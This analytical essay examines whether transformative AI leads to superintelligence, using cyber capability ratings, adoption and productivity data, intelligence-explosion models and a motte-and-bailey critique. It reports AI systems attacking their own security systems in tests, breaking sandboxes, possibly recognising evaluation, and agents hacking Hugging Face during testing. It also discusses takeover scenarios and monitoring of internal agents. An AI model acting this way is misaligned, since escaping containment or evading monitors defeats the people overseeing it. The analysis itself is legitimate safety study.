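OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

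Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protective "sandbox" to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

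This is strong evidence of a rare and dangerous skill, but OpenAI was evaluating its own model. The examples it described involve a browser and an operating system, whereas one of its conditions for the rating is success against many critical systems. Hacking is also only one of Bostrom's six cognitive superpowers, so a model could earn the rating and still be poor at strategy or persuasion.

The rating describes what a model can do, which can differ from what it tends to do. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, the less capable model, tried this in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although it may have recognised that it was being tested.

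OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity only in February. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was "Critical", and it confirmed that rating 25 days later. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that another model received the rating in November. OpenAI said its researchers had used that model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. This claim has outside support, because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed the flaws as high severity and began to release fixes.

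The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. That seems sensible, but it makes economic impact a worse warning sign. If developers hold back the abilities they consider most dangerous, those abilities will have few users and little effect on the economy. A model can also do harm before it has any customers, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during testing.

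### A quarter of American firms

The economy changed much less over the same months. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that the US Census Bureau found 22% of businesses using AI at the end of July 2026, four percentage points more than at the start of the year. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for early October and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November. In July, businesses' answers had implied a rise of about three points over six months, but that rise took only 14 weeks.

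The Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. A bakery that asks a chatbot for a slogan therefore counts as much as a bank that runs AI all day. Tran reports that in February about half of the businesses using AI did not seem to use it for any of the tasks the Bureau specified, and that only 2% of employers had cut jobs because of AI. Garcia Luna (2026) notes in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* that most businesses that don't use AI say it doesn't apply to their operations.

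Changes in the question also make the trend harder to read. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so older figures aren't comparable. Since October 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The share was 24.6% just before that change and 24.2% just after, so the new name made little visible difference. (A shop that uses software to forecast prices now counts as a user of "super intelligence", which is very far from Bostrom's meaning.)

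Other surveys give much higher figures, as Allen (2026) shows by comparing three of them in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Some count workers instead of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives more weight to firms with more employees. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts firms that pay for AI, using an index from Ramp, a company that handles business spending.

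| What is counted | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI | 18% | December 2025 | Allen |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Workers who use it at work every day | 12% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Workers whose firms have adopted AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
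| Businesses that pay for AI | More than 50% | September 2026 | St. Louis Fed |

About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while large firms employ most workers and use AI more. That explains much of the gap between counting firms and counting workers, but not why two surveys that both weight firms by employment found 32% and 78%. Allen suggests that people may interpret the questions differently, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report using AI. Ramp's index misses free tools, and Ramp's customers may not be typical. None of these figures measures how much authority AI has in a firm, or what the best model could do if someone misused it.

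Productivity figures measure economic impact more directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that increase for the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The latest year was therefore about average for a period that began three years before ChatGPT. This is good evidence that no transition on the scale of the industrial revolution has reached the US economy, though growth might have been slower without AI.

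The Tribune also reports that labour's share of output fell to 53%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues would expect such a fall if people were losing economic leverage, but the figure doesn't show whether AI contributed to it.

### Why more code led to little more software

Software is a useful test because programmers adopted AI early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

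But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. More new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces, but total use of these apps in their first three months did not increase. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, and they didn't cover software that companies write for their own use. Their results count changes and releases, so they can't show how capable the AI is or how much a release is worth.

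Their explanation is that people still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for scarce human attention. A simplified version of their model has one stage and gives the two inputs equal weight:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount of code, H is human effort, Y is finished software, and all three start at 1. If AI doubles the code while human effort stays the same, finished software increases by 21%. Ten times as much code increases it by 26%, and an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more.

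An attacker can avoid many of these bottlenecks. A hacking tool doesn't need to pass a careful review or attract customers, and it can do damage the first time it works. A plan to take over the world, however, has many steps, and some of them may depend on factories, power lines or human helpers. Very fast progress in hacking would not help much if those steps stayed slow.

### A forecast of 0.4%

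The choice of milestone can change a forecast greatly. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders capped the cost at $25 an hour, including any robot bodies, and took the definition to require large-scale deployment by 2043. They listed ten necessary steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

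| Step | Probability | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
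| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely" estimates a 24% chance that people will invent both the necessary algorithms and a way for AI to learn faster than humans, about 60 times its estimate for the whole transformation. An AI as intelligent as a person could advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers without meeting the paper's definition of transformative AGI, because it might cost too much to run.

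Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also say that their definition leaves out scenarios in which a superintelligence kills people in a single strike, perhaps with viruses or tiny robots. The price of its labour would not matter in these scenarios, because it would have to succeed only once. They set them aside because they thought the judges were worried about AI doing ordinary tasks in bulk. Their 0.4% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and they agree that AGI is a potential existential threat.

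With about 16 years left, the economic part of their definition is still far from being met. Their 60% estimate for algorithms now looks low for computer work, but Astra's hacking is little evidence about the physical skills they also had in mind, such as walking and driving.

Their cost estimate is easier to challenge. They put the brain's computing at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's best guess. They also thought that hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve by no more than 100 times within 15 years. If Carlsmith is right, most or all of that shortfall disappears. Raising the 16% to 100% would bring their total to 2.5%, and treating the algorithms and fast learning as certain too would bring it to about 10%. The later steps would probably also become more likely, because early success would leave more years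 to build robots and chip factories. Even so, someone who is optimistic about AI's abilities would get a fairly low probability under a demanding economic definition.

### The case for judging AI by its impact

Impressive demonstrations often mislead people. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive and graded 27 overoptimistic; the other four had not yet come due. A car that drives well on a sunny test route may still fail in the unusual situations the job also involves. Benchmarks have similar weaknesses, which is why OpenAI did not rely on Astra's perfect score. Someone who waits for economic impact will ignore systems that do well only in demonstrations.

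A more important defence is that a large-scale takeover may need wide deployment. The hundreds of millions of AIs in Karnofsky's scenario would almost certainly show up in statistics on jobs, electricity and investment. If takeover requires that many, warning signs should be visible in economic data years in advance.

The defence is much weaker if AIs could win from a few important positions. Cotra's scenario could begin in a single AI company, with hidden copies of a model gradually taking control of it. The Census Bureau's survey would count that company as one business even if it had handed most of its research to its own models. Wide deployment may also make a dangerous system harder to remove, so a warning that comes only once AI is widely deployed could come late.

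The kind of milestone worth watching therefore depends on the danger:

| Danger | Most useful early sign | What economic figures would show |
|---|---|---|
| A serious cyberattack, by people or by AI acting alone | Tests of hacking ability and of whether the model respects limits | Little before the attack |
| A single strike by a superintelligence | Tests of general ability, unless the AI hides it | Possibly nothing |
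| AIs taking control of an AI company | Records of what the company's AIs do and what access they have | Almost nothing |
| Takeover by numbers | The number of AIs and the machines they control | A great deal, if they measure more than adoption |
| Gradual disempowerment | People's share of income, and whether strikes still matter | Much of the economic loss |
| Seizure of power by a small group | How far machines have replaced soldiers and police | Little |

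Capability tests could miss gradual disempowerment almost completely. A firm might use the same model to replace ten more clerks every year. The model's scores would not change, but the remaining clerks would find it harder to disrupt the firm by striking.

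## Does automated AI research lead from transformative AI to superintelligence?

Many writers argue that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, those systems will soon build something far better, and Bostrom's argument about superintelligence will apply again. This is the most widely used bridging premise, meaning a further claim needed to get from "AI transforms the world" to "humans lose control". Good's intelligence explosion began with a machine that surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity, but this newer version needs only AI that can replace the research staff of an AI company.

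With this premise, the argument still depends on superintelligence, but at a later step. Anyone who relies on the premise still has to believe that an intellect far beyond ours will exist, and that it would have dangerous goals, hide them and defeat us. Someone who doubted all this in 2014 can still doubt it, but now has more to examine. People can at least try to measure AI companies' research staff, chips and rates of progress, while nobody could measure Bostrom's "recalcitrance".

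The argument from automated AI research applies only to some kinds of transformative AI. A mass surveillance system could transform a country without being able to improve any AI. Karnofsky's PASTA could improve AI, since AI research is a science, but so could a system that automates only AI research. Such a system might do all of its developer's research before the wider economy had changed much, so the argument depends on what AI can do, regardless of how much it has changed the world.

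### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of this argument in 2024. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, greatly speeding up AI progress requires automating only one job, that of the AI researcher. The drop-in remote worker could do that job, since it is done mostly on computers. Aschenbrenner thought that after a few more years of growth in computing, there could be as many as 100 million "human-equivalent" AI researchers, who would fit a decade of progress in algorithms into one year.

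Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms were becoming more efficient by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. If automated research compressed ten years of progress at that rate into one, a developer would need only about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power to get the same result at the end of that year.

Aschenbrenner's forecast is less extravagant than it sounds, because it already allows for a great deal of wasted and duplicated effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do AI software research of any kind. The automated workforce in Aschenbrenner's forecast would be hundreds of times larger, yet he expected it to work only ten times as fast.

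The size of the workforce is more doubtful. Eth and Davidson point out that the first AI able to do all of this research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand experts, and 100 million would do the work of tens of thousands. The field already has more people than that, although the cost of running each copy would probably fall quickly.

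Aschenbrenner also had reasons to expect the intelligence explosion either soon or not for a long time. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thought spending on AI could not keep outgrowing the economy, and that some hardware gains, such as the move to chips designed for AI, could happen only once. By the end of the decade, researchers would also have found many of the easier algorithms. Automated researchers that arrived later would have slower-growing computing power and harder problems.

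Even if Leopold Aschenbrenner is right that automated AI research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, it is hard to say what that progress would produce. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. A similar jump from expert level might well reach superintelligence, but this is an analogy, and there is no known example of the level above expert on that scale.

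### When each improvement speeds up the next

Eth and Davidson work out what such an acceleration depends on. They suppose that AI can do every task in AI research and that the number of chips then stays fixed, so all further progress has to come from software. They use "software" to mean everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools that people build around a model.

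Eth and Davidson's simplest example starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows, which they call a "fizzle". But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs can write them in a month and a half, and if the number of papers needed keeps growing by half, the next doubling takes a little over a month. New ideas become harder to find in both cases, but in the second case the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed.

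Forethought expresses the balance as a single number, r: the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the work anyone has ever done in the field. If S is the level of software and W is cumulative effort, then

S ∝ W^r

To double S, W must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But with software twice as good, the AIs also do twice as much work a month. The length of each doubling compared with the last is therefore

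2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Total time for ten doublings | Total if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | About 25 times the first | Two years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 times the first | Ten months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 6 times the first | Six months |

Eth and Davidson count any software improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Ten doublings therefore help as much as running about a thousand times as many copies, which doesn't mean the AI is a thousand times as clever.

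When r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a little over nine months. This can't happen, and Eth and Davidson don't claim that it will. Chips can run only so fast, and there must be some best possible program for them, so r has to fall eventually. Eth and Davidson say it's very uncertain how much progress would happen before then.

The initial speed also matters. If the first doubling took a week instead of a month, ten doublings at r = 0.8 would take less than six months, slightly less time than at r = 1.2 with a first doubling of one month. So a fizzle isn't necessarily slow enough to be safe. In Forethought's example, with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software still improves about thirtyfold within a year.

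This model also makes the old dispute about Bostrom's growth equation testable. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to r = 1. Benthall's case, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence and growth settles at a steady rate, corresponds to r = ½. Bostrom and Benthall could only argue about which was more plausible, but researchers can estimate r from the history of software. The curve is also smooth throughout, so someone can reject Garfinkel's "sudden emergence" and still expect fast progress from human-level AI to something much better.

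### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the work, because human research has also produced software doublings. Eth and Davidson began with language models. By one estimate, the computing needed to train a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. The price of running a model of given quality had halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware explains part of that. They settled on a software doubling time of six months, compared it with the growth in the number of researchers, and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1.

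Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, took a lower value. They are economists and AI researchers, and their lead author works at METR. They assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research inputs, meaning staff and computing, also triple. On these figures r is 1, exactly on the boundary. They also list several other estimates of progress in algorithms. If research inputs triple each year in every case, the estimates imply very different values of r:

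| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, another estimate | 3 times | 1 |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, another estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is also uncertain. If inputs had only doubled each year, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply an r of about 1.6. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1, which is the most important question for the argument. I would not put much weight on any central estimate, including those near 1.

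### Chips, experiments and the last few tasks

Another problem with the historical estimates favours the sceptics. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who studied the returns to software research at Epoch AI, have stressed that experiments need computing as well as researchers. Both grew during the years the estimates cover, but in Forethought's scenario the supply of chips stays fixed. This could matter a lot, because OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

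Suppose labour and computing contribute equally to research, so that doubling only one of them raises research effort by about 41%. If r is 1.2, each doubling of software needs 1.78 times as much work as the last, but the larger AI workforce supplies only 1.41 times as much each month. Each doubling therefore takes 26% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take 35 times as long as the first, compared with six times as long without the bottleneck. The slowdown is worse if labour and computing are poor substitutes for each other, as code and human attention are in Demirer and colleagues' study of software.

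Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. If an improvement halves that amount, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the bottleneck in the example disappears. Aschenbrenner similarly argued that AI researchers could use scarce chips better by testing ideas on small models and catching bugs before a large run.

These are good replies as long as small experiments are informative about large models. There is some evidence that they often aren't. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that progress in algorithms had mostly helped large-scale training, and Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show why this matters:

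C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is the amount of computing used for training. Suppose T is 100. Improving A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving A again, from 100 to 1,000, doesn't raise C at all unless T also increases. If capability worked this way, even a large number of brilliant AI researchers would soon run out of useful things to discover. The real limit is probably less strict, but nobody knows by how much.

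A developer can't easily fit ten doublings into six months if each new model takes three months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs, and that some improvements don't require a new model.

Another objection is that some parts of AI research may be hard to automate. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research as a whole could go at most 20 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an early case at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude produced more code. Eth and Davidson reply that all the researchers could then move to the remaining 5%, which would get up to 20 times as much attention as before. But many of them may not be good at this work if it depends on judging which ideas are worth pursuing. The speed-up, though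 dramatic, would also happen only once. For research to keep accelerating with a fixed human staff, AI would have to take over the remaining tasks too.

The philosopher David Thorstad raised the most general doubt in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find in nearly every field, and that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not given strong enough evidence that AI research is an exception. One of his examples is that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

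His example is encouraging for people who expect an explosion. Chip density doubled about 20 times over those four decades, while research effort doubled just over four times, so r for chips was nearly 5. Chips didn't improve explosively because humans did the research, not the chips. Diminishing returns are compatible with an explosion if they set in slowly enough.

Thorstad's point about how much each doubling improves performance is stronger. He notes that exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance at chess. Language models show the same pattern on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that each doubling of training computing adds about 4.5 points. If each doubling of software adds as much, ten would add about 45 points. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet,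 from February 2025, and the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points. A gain almost three times as large would be very impressive, but no one knows what score a superintelligence would get.

The gain might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter elsewhere. An AI that can check its own results in seconds may keep getting better at making training cheaper while improving slowly at diplomacy, biology or running a factory. Some of the narrow gains would soon reach a limit. For example, software that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can only double that efficiency. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in "virtually all" domains, so a narrow explosion could produce a system that is superhuman at AI research but not in most other domains. Cunningham and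 colleagues allow that such a system might discover a much better way of learning, which would then help in every domain.

### What companies measured in 2026

By 2026 people could check whether the process had begun. Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the loop from better AI to better research and back had become. They multiplied three quantities: the return to research, which is r in Forethought's model, the extra research effort that comes from better AI, and the extra capability that comes from better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. They took the first as 1 and the last as 6.5, so the condition is

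1 × x × 6.5 > 1, or x > 0.15

This means one more point on the Epoch index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching models raised its research output by 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by 9%. Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive, up from little or no measurable benefit 16 points earlier, and a 9% gain compounded 16 times is fourfold. A 15% gain per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and they think the benefit of each point has been rising, so the figure for the newest models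 could be higher.

Anthropic's own measurements look more dramatic. In September, the company published an index that rates tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates in more than 90% of the work, which means it does large parts under close direction. It doesn't work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

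Anthropic compiled the index from internal messages and documents, and used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, they show who does the work, not how fast it goes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk assessment that AI had made research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Employees, however, felt four times as productive. One would expect this gap if review, experiments and training runs had not sped up as much as writing code.

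Most of the other published figures also come from the companies:

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Anthropic, about itself |
| Research decisions in which Claude did better than people | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models of 2025 | Anthropic, about its own model |
| Share of research computing spent on internal coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, about itself |
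| Technical workers' gain in productivity | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers, in a METR survey |

More recent figures continue the trend but don't settle what it means. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a running list kept by a commentator, records Anthropic's claim in November that Claude writes more than 90% of the changes merged into the company's core code, with human guidance. In May, the company had put the share at more than 80%. This measure becomes less informative as it approaches 100%, because it can't rise much further however much the models improve.

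In early September, OpenAI published its own update on automating research. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Pauses like this could slow progress even if AI did all of the research.

Researchers have also studied how well AI does research on its own, and Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies with mixed results. Si and colleagues found in 2025 that people rated AI-generated ideas for AI research highly compared with human ones. But in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra drew lessons from four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in choosing what to pursue and in carrying out the work. Four attempts are very few, and newer models may do better.

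Surveys are a particularly weak part of this evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from staff about their own productivity. METR also criticised Anthropic for neglecting that AI research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. That criticism also applies to some uses of Forethought's model, since r describes only what happens after full automation.

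An intelligence explosion might not be obvious when it starts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* compares the strength of the feedback from AI self-improvement with the rate at which progress gets harder. This is similar to how epidemiologists measure the number of people each patient infects. An outbreak can be growing while there are still few cases, and AI research could likewise become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Fast progress can also have other causes, such as more chips. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University policy research centre, concludes that an extreme scenario may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that the available evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

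### Who would be ahead, and for how long

Even if AI researchers build a superintelligence, Bostrom's argument still requires one system to be far ahead of the others. Whether automated research would produce such a lead also depends on r.

Suppose two companies follow the same path, with the second two months behind, and their software takes one month to double in quality for the first time. If r is 1, the leader's software stays four times as good as the follower's. If r is 1.2, the leader's software is more than 20 times as good when it completes its tenth doubling. If r is 0.8, it is only about 1.3 times as good at that point. A small head start can therefore grow into something like a decisive strategic advantage or almost vanish, depending on which of these values of r is right, and nobody can currently tell.

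The calculation assumes the companies have equal numbers of chips and keep their discoveries to themselves. Neither is likely. A thief could copy a model's software much faster than a rival could build data centres, and employees who change jobs take ideas with them. A rival with ten times as many chips might overtake the leader. The leader could also slow down to make its systems safer, which would use up some of its lead.

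The system's makers might still control it after it pulled ahead. The danger would then come from the company or government in charge, as in the seizure of power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described. Automated research makes such a seizure easier in one respect, because a small group would no longer need the cooperation of thousands of human researchers, any of whom could quit or tell a journalist.

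If its makers don't control the system, the outcome depends on the system's goals. Faster research doesn't determine those goals, since an AI that designs its successor might pass on either good or bad ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic is "least certain" about whether alignment, the problem of giving AI the intended goals, can be solved if AI fully takes over its own development. The company worries that rare failures could compound from one generation to the next while people understood them less and less.

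Speed would make such failures harder to correct. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes one month, the tenth takes about 11 days. If a team then spent a month studying the system's behaviour, the software running at the end of that month would be about eight times more capable than the software they had set out to study. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that there would be no time for slow trial and error, and that some problems would arrive before any well-aligned superintelligence existed to help with them.

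People already see only a small part of what their automated researchers do. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked roughly 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

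## Is the switch of terms a motte-and-bailey?

People who argue from automated AI research at least explain how they get from transformative AI to superintelligence. Writers who leave out a step like that can be accused of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending an easy claim when challenged while drawing conclusions from a harder one. Here the easy claim would be that AI will matter as much as the industrial revolution did, and the harder one would be that AI will probably escape human control for good.

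### Shackel's castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named the fallacy after a type of medieval castle. The castle had a stone tower on a mound (the motte), surrounded by an area of land (the bailey) with a ditch around it. People wanted to live in the bailey, but the ditch could stop only a small attack. During a bigger one, they withdrew to the dark, damp tower until the attackers gave up, then moved back to the bailey.

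In an argument, the bailey is the claim someone wants to make, and the motte is a duller claim they can defend. Shackel gives the example of Michel Foucault, who made striking claims about truth, such as that truth is already power. Foucault also wrote that "truth" should mean a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Under that definition, the striking claims become ordinary remarks about institutions, which he could retreat to whenever someone objected.

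Retreating once to an easier claim isn't enough to make someone guilty of a motte-and-bailey. Shackel thought such a doctrine survives by "systematic vacillation", so its defenders have to return to the claim that is harder to defend after the critic has gone. The charge therefore doesn't apply to someone who concedes the harder claim by retreating for good, or to someone who holds both claims and defends each with separate reasons.

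*All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) helped popularise the term "motte-and-bailey", which is now a common accusation in online arguments. Shackel himself called the diagnosis "invariably fatal" to a doctrine. *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* (2016) cites this as one of his stronger claims and suggests that obscurities in his account complicate it. The claim does seem too strong, because a bad defence of a doctrine doesn't make the doctrine false. A prediction that AI will escape human control could come true even if people had defended it dishonestly for years.

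### What the charge would look like

Suppose an adviser tells a minister that people will probably lose control to AI by 2045, and cites a forecast that AI will do most paid work by then. The minister asks why AI that does paid work would take control. The adviser replies that no serious person doubts AI will transform the economy. The next week, the adviser repeats the warning and the forecast to another minister. Investment figures, test scores and surveys about jobs would be evidence for the adviser's reply, but not for the warning.

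No well-known critic seems to have made exactly this charge, but people have made similar ones. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people of switching between three claims about intelligence and goals. The easiest to defend is that a highly intelligent AI could in theory have almost any goal. A harder one is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly. The hardest is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so AI is almost certain to be incompatible with human survival.

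The post's author polled readers on what the orthogonality thesis implies. In one poll, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that there is no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In another, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The polls are too small to show much more than that people disagree about what the thesis means. The author doesn't think Bostrom or Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the two main papers on it, meant to mislead anyone.

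*Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* raises a concern about a different shift, from warnings about superintelligence to demands for sweeping regulation. It also discusses a version of the fallacy in which nobody changes position, because different people hold the motte and the bailey. For example, a scientist makes a careful claim, and others repeat it without the caveats.

This could easily happen to forecasts of transformative AI. A forecaster might define the term, give a wide range of dates and say nothing about takeover. After newspapers and podcasts repeat the forecast, listeners may remember the middle date as the year AI takes over. An older post quoted in *Mottes and Baileys* suggests that writers who expect this and do nothing about it are close to dishonest. That is harsh on writers whom strangers misquote, but it's reasonable when a sentence such as "this is not a forecast of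 takeover" would prevent much of the confusion.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The most fully developed criticism of this kind concerns the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
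3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises but think each is true only in its own sense of "intelligence". The premise about losing control refers to general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. The premise about goals refers to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one already has. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

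Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the AI should be able to reflect on its goals, as people do, and perhaps replace a silly one. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see how the AI becomes dangerous. A superb chess program deals only with the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to notice things outside the game, for example that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can notice this could not also notice that some things matter more than winning.

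In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could consider any thought a person can without having to accept it. Greater intelligence makes someone less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, an AI that measures value only by games of Go won will reject as false the claim that killing everyone is bad even if the number of wins stays the same.

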